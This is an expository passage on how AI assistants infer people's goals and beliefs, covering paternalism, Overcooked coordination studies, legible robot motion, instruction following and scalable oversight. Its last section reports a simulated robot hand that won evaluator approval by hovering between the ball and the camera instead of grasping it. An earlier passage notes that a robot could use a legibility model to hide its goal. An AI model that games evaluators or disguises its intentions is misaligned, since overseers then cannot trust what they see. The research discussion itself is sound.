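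Even small children may take a person's beliefs into account when working out what he wants. In 2009, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello had 18-month-olds watch a man try to open a box that had once held his toy. If he hadn't seen someone move the toy to another box, the children tended to go to the other box for him. If he had seen the move, they tended to help him open the box he was struggling with. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

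Suppose the walker is setting off along the road when she meets a guide who knows that the bridge is open. She may doubt that it is open but not mind crossing it, or she may know it is open but dislike crossing it, which would lower her utility by 4. The guide's explanation takes time, which lowers her utility by 0.5, and she then takes whichever route she thinks is better.

| What the guide does | If she doubts it is open | If she dislikes it |
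|---|---|---|
| Walks with her along the road | 6 | 6 |
| Steers her onto the bridge | 9 | 5 |
| Tells her it is open and lets her choose | 8.5 | 5.5 |

If the guide gives doubt a probability of less than 1/6, the road is best on average. Telling her is best between 1/6 and 1/2, and steering her onto the bridge is best above 1/2. The threshold for steering depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If she might dislike the bridge by 10 instead of 4, the guide would have to be 93% sure that doubt is the right explanation before steering her. Telling her is safer because it lets her use what she knows about her own preferences, and her reaction also shows the guide which explanation was right.

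An assistant can't always help by explaining. A Lunar Lander player has no time for a physics lesson while she is flying, and knowing the physics might not improve her timing, so Reddy and colleagues' assistant corrected her actions instead of her beliefs. In other cases, the person wants help learning a task rather than completing it. A child who is tying his shoelaces wrongly may want to learn to do it himself, and then an assistant that ties them for him has misunderstood his objective.

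The objection to overriding someone's action is that it takes away a decision that was hers to make. The calculation above can include part of this objection. If having the guide decide for her makes the walker worse off by just 0.5, steering her can never be better than telling her. But the objection goes further, because people may be entitled to decide for themselves even when they choose badly.

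John Stuart Mill discussed almost the same case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, one may seize him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, however, only he can judge whether it is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. (Mill made exceptions, including for children.)

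An assistant can rarely be as sure of a person's wishes as Mill's passer-by is, because someone who doesn't know about a danger can behave the same way as someone who has accepted it. But completing the action can also work against what the person wants. If a woman asks for the jar of salt because she thinks it is sugar, handing it to her respects her request but spoils her coffee. Telling her it is salt respects both the request and the reason for it, so it seems the best default when there is time and a mistake in the meantime would do little harm.

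### Cooking with people in Overcooked

An assistant also has to coordinate its movements with its partner's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points.

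Developers often train game-playing systems by having them play against copies of themselves. In a competitive two-player game, expecting an opponent to play perfectly is safe, because the opponent's mistakes only help the AI. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the AI expects to earn 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the same expectation is dangerous. In their second example, the AI chooses a plan that earns 8 if both players do their part, and gets 1 because the human doesn't do theirs.

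The researchers trained some agents to play with copies of themselves and others to play within a small population of agents. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning to build two models of human play, each from half of the games. They trained a third kind of agent to play with one of these models. In simulation, the agents trained without human data did very well with one another but much worse with the human model that had not been used in training.

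They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its lead over both the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. However, the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the player seemed more interested in testing the AI than in making soup. When they included the uncooperative games, the lead over the self-trained agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

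The advantage of training with a human model was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In one ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually expected everyone to go round in the same direction. When a person went the other way, these agents kept bumping into them until the person gave in. The agent trained with the human model could either lead or follow.

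A wrong model of the partner can also do harm. One planning algorithm worked well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly inaccurate.

In this study, the human model only had to predict movements, because everybody wanted to deliver as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of high-scoring partners, whose only goal was points, ignored the player's preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

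Other researchers have tried to prepare agents for partners with different habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four kinds of agent in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained to cope with a range of conventions, averaged more than the 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner. The evidence is thin, since the p-value was 0.045 and the comparison covers one kitchen.

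### Making a robot's intentions clear

The people in the ring-shaped kitchen had to guess where the AI was going. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished two properties that make a robot's movements easier to understand. A movement is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer the goal from the movement.

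To move legibly, a robot needs a model of how the observer infers goals. Suppose the observer expects it to prefer short paths. If it started at $S$ and is now at $Q$, the probability of goal $G$ is then roughly

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\, e^{D(S,G) - D(Q,G)},$$

where $D$ is the shortest distance between two points. This is much like the method that predicted where a taxi was going, except that here the observed agent does the calculation, to choose its own path.

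For example, a robot's hand starts 4 units away from a row of cups. One cup is 1 unit to the left of centre, and the target cup is 1 unit to the right. Halfway through a straight reach, the hand is 0.5 units to the right of centre. If it swings out to 1.5 units instead, the whole reach is 11% longer. The table shows the probability an observer should assign to the target cup at the halfway point, with just these two cups or with a third, 3 units to the right of centre.

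| Movement | Two cups | Three cups |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61% | 41% |
| Wide | 76% | 35% |

With two cups, the wide movement makes the robot's goal clearer. With three, it suggests that the robot wants the furthest cup, so the straight movement is better. A robot that hasn't noticed that its partner can see a third cup will therefore make the wide movement to help her, but mislead her instead.

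The formula also never penalises exaggeration. When there are two cups, the imaginary observer becomes more certain the further the hand swings out, but a real observer may start to think the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the movement could depart from an efficient one. A robot could use the same model to hide its goal, much as a spoofer places orders to make others misjudge what she wants.

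Another option is to show the robot's plans directly, without changing its movements. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the Overcooked screen to show the human player where the AI will probably go next.

### Combining instructions with actions

People can also say what they want, but they leave out what they expect to be clear from context. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that interprets a person's instructions together with their actions. In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The assistant has to work out that she wants three of each.

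It assumes that she has a plan for both of them, carries out her part and sometimes describes some of the rest. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible goal, compute a joint plan, with softmax choice to allow for mistakes.
2. Work out how likely her actions would be under each plan.
3. Use a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say what she said.
4. Combine these into a probability for each goal.
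5. Take the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals.

The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person it is helping wants. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it might infer that she wants something she can achieve without its help.

The researchers tested it on 30 puzzles in which keys open doors to four coloured gems, and on 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability it gave the true goal.

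| Evidence used | Key puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 74% | 63% |
| Instructions only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

A hundred people who judged the key puzzles averaged 67%. Nobody could reach 100%, because some puzzles didn't contain enough information. The assistant could often help anyway, for example by unlocking the one door that led to both gems the person might want. In the key puzzles, the alternative methods needed 26% to 68% more steps to reach the person's goal.

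The tests somewhat favoured the method, since the researchers designed the problems to need both kinds of evidence and measured the savings with a simulated person who followed the joint plan. The assistant also considers every possible goal, which isn't feasible in a real household, and it can't ask questions. Its model of the person doesn't include false beliefs. If she asks for a red key because she misremembers the colour of a door, the assistant will look for a goal that actually requires a red key.

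### Predicting partners with short programs

Working out a partner's goals may be unnecessary if she is only following a routine. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that one can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without knowing where she is going. Their method, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that might explain a person's movements. It uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit those movements, then runs the best ones to predict what the person will do next.

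ROTE was tested in a grid where people acted out ten routines, such as patrolling the edge or moving coloured blocks. Its best version got 33% of actions right when predicting several steps ahead. Asking a language model directly got at most 18%, and AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals, got 16%. Guessing among the six possible actions would get about 17%, so only ROTE clearly beat chance.

ROTE did about as well as human predictors overall, but people were better when the routine had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test also suited ROTE, because the researchers had given the players routines to act out. A program that predicts what someone will do may be enough for a robot that has to keep out of that person's way. It is less useful for working out how to help if something blocks the person's path, because it need not represent the person's goal.

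### What an evaluator believes happened

People who give feedback on an AI system's behaviour have to interpret what it did, so their feedback depends on what they think happened. In an early experiment by OpenAI researchers, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. A method that assumes this approval means the hand grasped the ball will reward it for hovering in front of the ball.

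Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose assigning the feedback to what the evaluator believed she saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Let $R_i$ be how much she values feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ how much of it was really present, and $\epsilon_i$ how much of it she believes was present. Then

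$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{her score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i.$$

Suppose a programmer scores code by whether it works and whether it has a security flaw. She gives 2 both to a working program without a flaw and to a working program with a flaw she doesn't notice. An observer who assumes she saw the flaw will conclude that she doesn't mind it, but one who knows she missed it learns only that working code is worth 2 to her, because neither score depends on how much she minds flaws. If she then gives −3 to a working program with a flaw she does notice, the flaw must be worth −5 to her, so the flawed program she scored at 2 is also worth −3 to her.

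Lang and Forré prove that, in general, an observer can recover the true value of every possible behaviour if and only if any change to $R$ that leaves all the evaluator's scores the same also leaves all the true values the same. This condition holds if the true features of each behaviour are a weighted combination of features that she believed were present in the examples she scored. The observer can therefore recover the true values even if she misjudged some examples, as the programmer did, provided the observer knows what she believed and the other examples supply the missing information. Prior knowledge of her values can also supply missing information.

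For this to work, the observer must know which features matter to the evaluator, how much of each was present and how much of each she believed was present. The theory also assumes that values add up across features and, in its main version, that the evaluator can give exact scores.

Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by allowing a substitute for the true model of her beliefs. The substitute must be flexible enough to reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the true model allows. If her scores then leave only one possible set of true values, that set is correct. But extra flexibility can add ambiguity, so a substitute may fit her feedback without determining what she wants. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that these include the concepts people use. They did not test this proposal experimentally, and it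 would require a way to check that the AI model represents what the evaluator believes as well as what actually happened.
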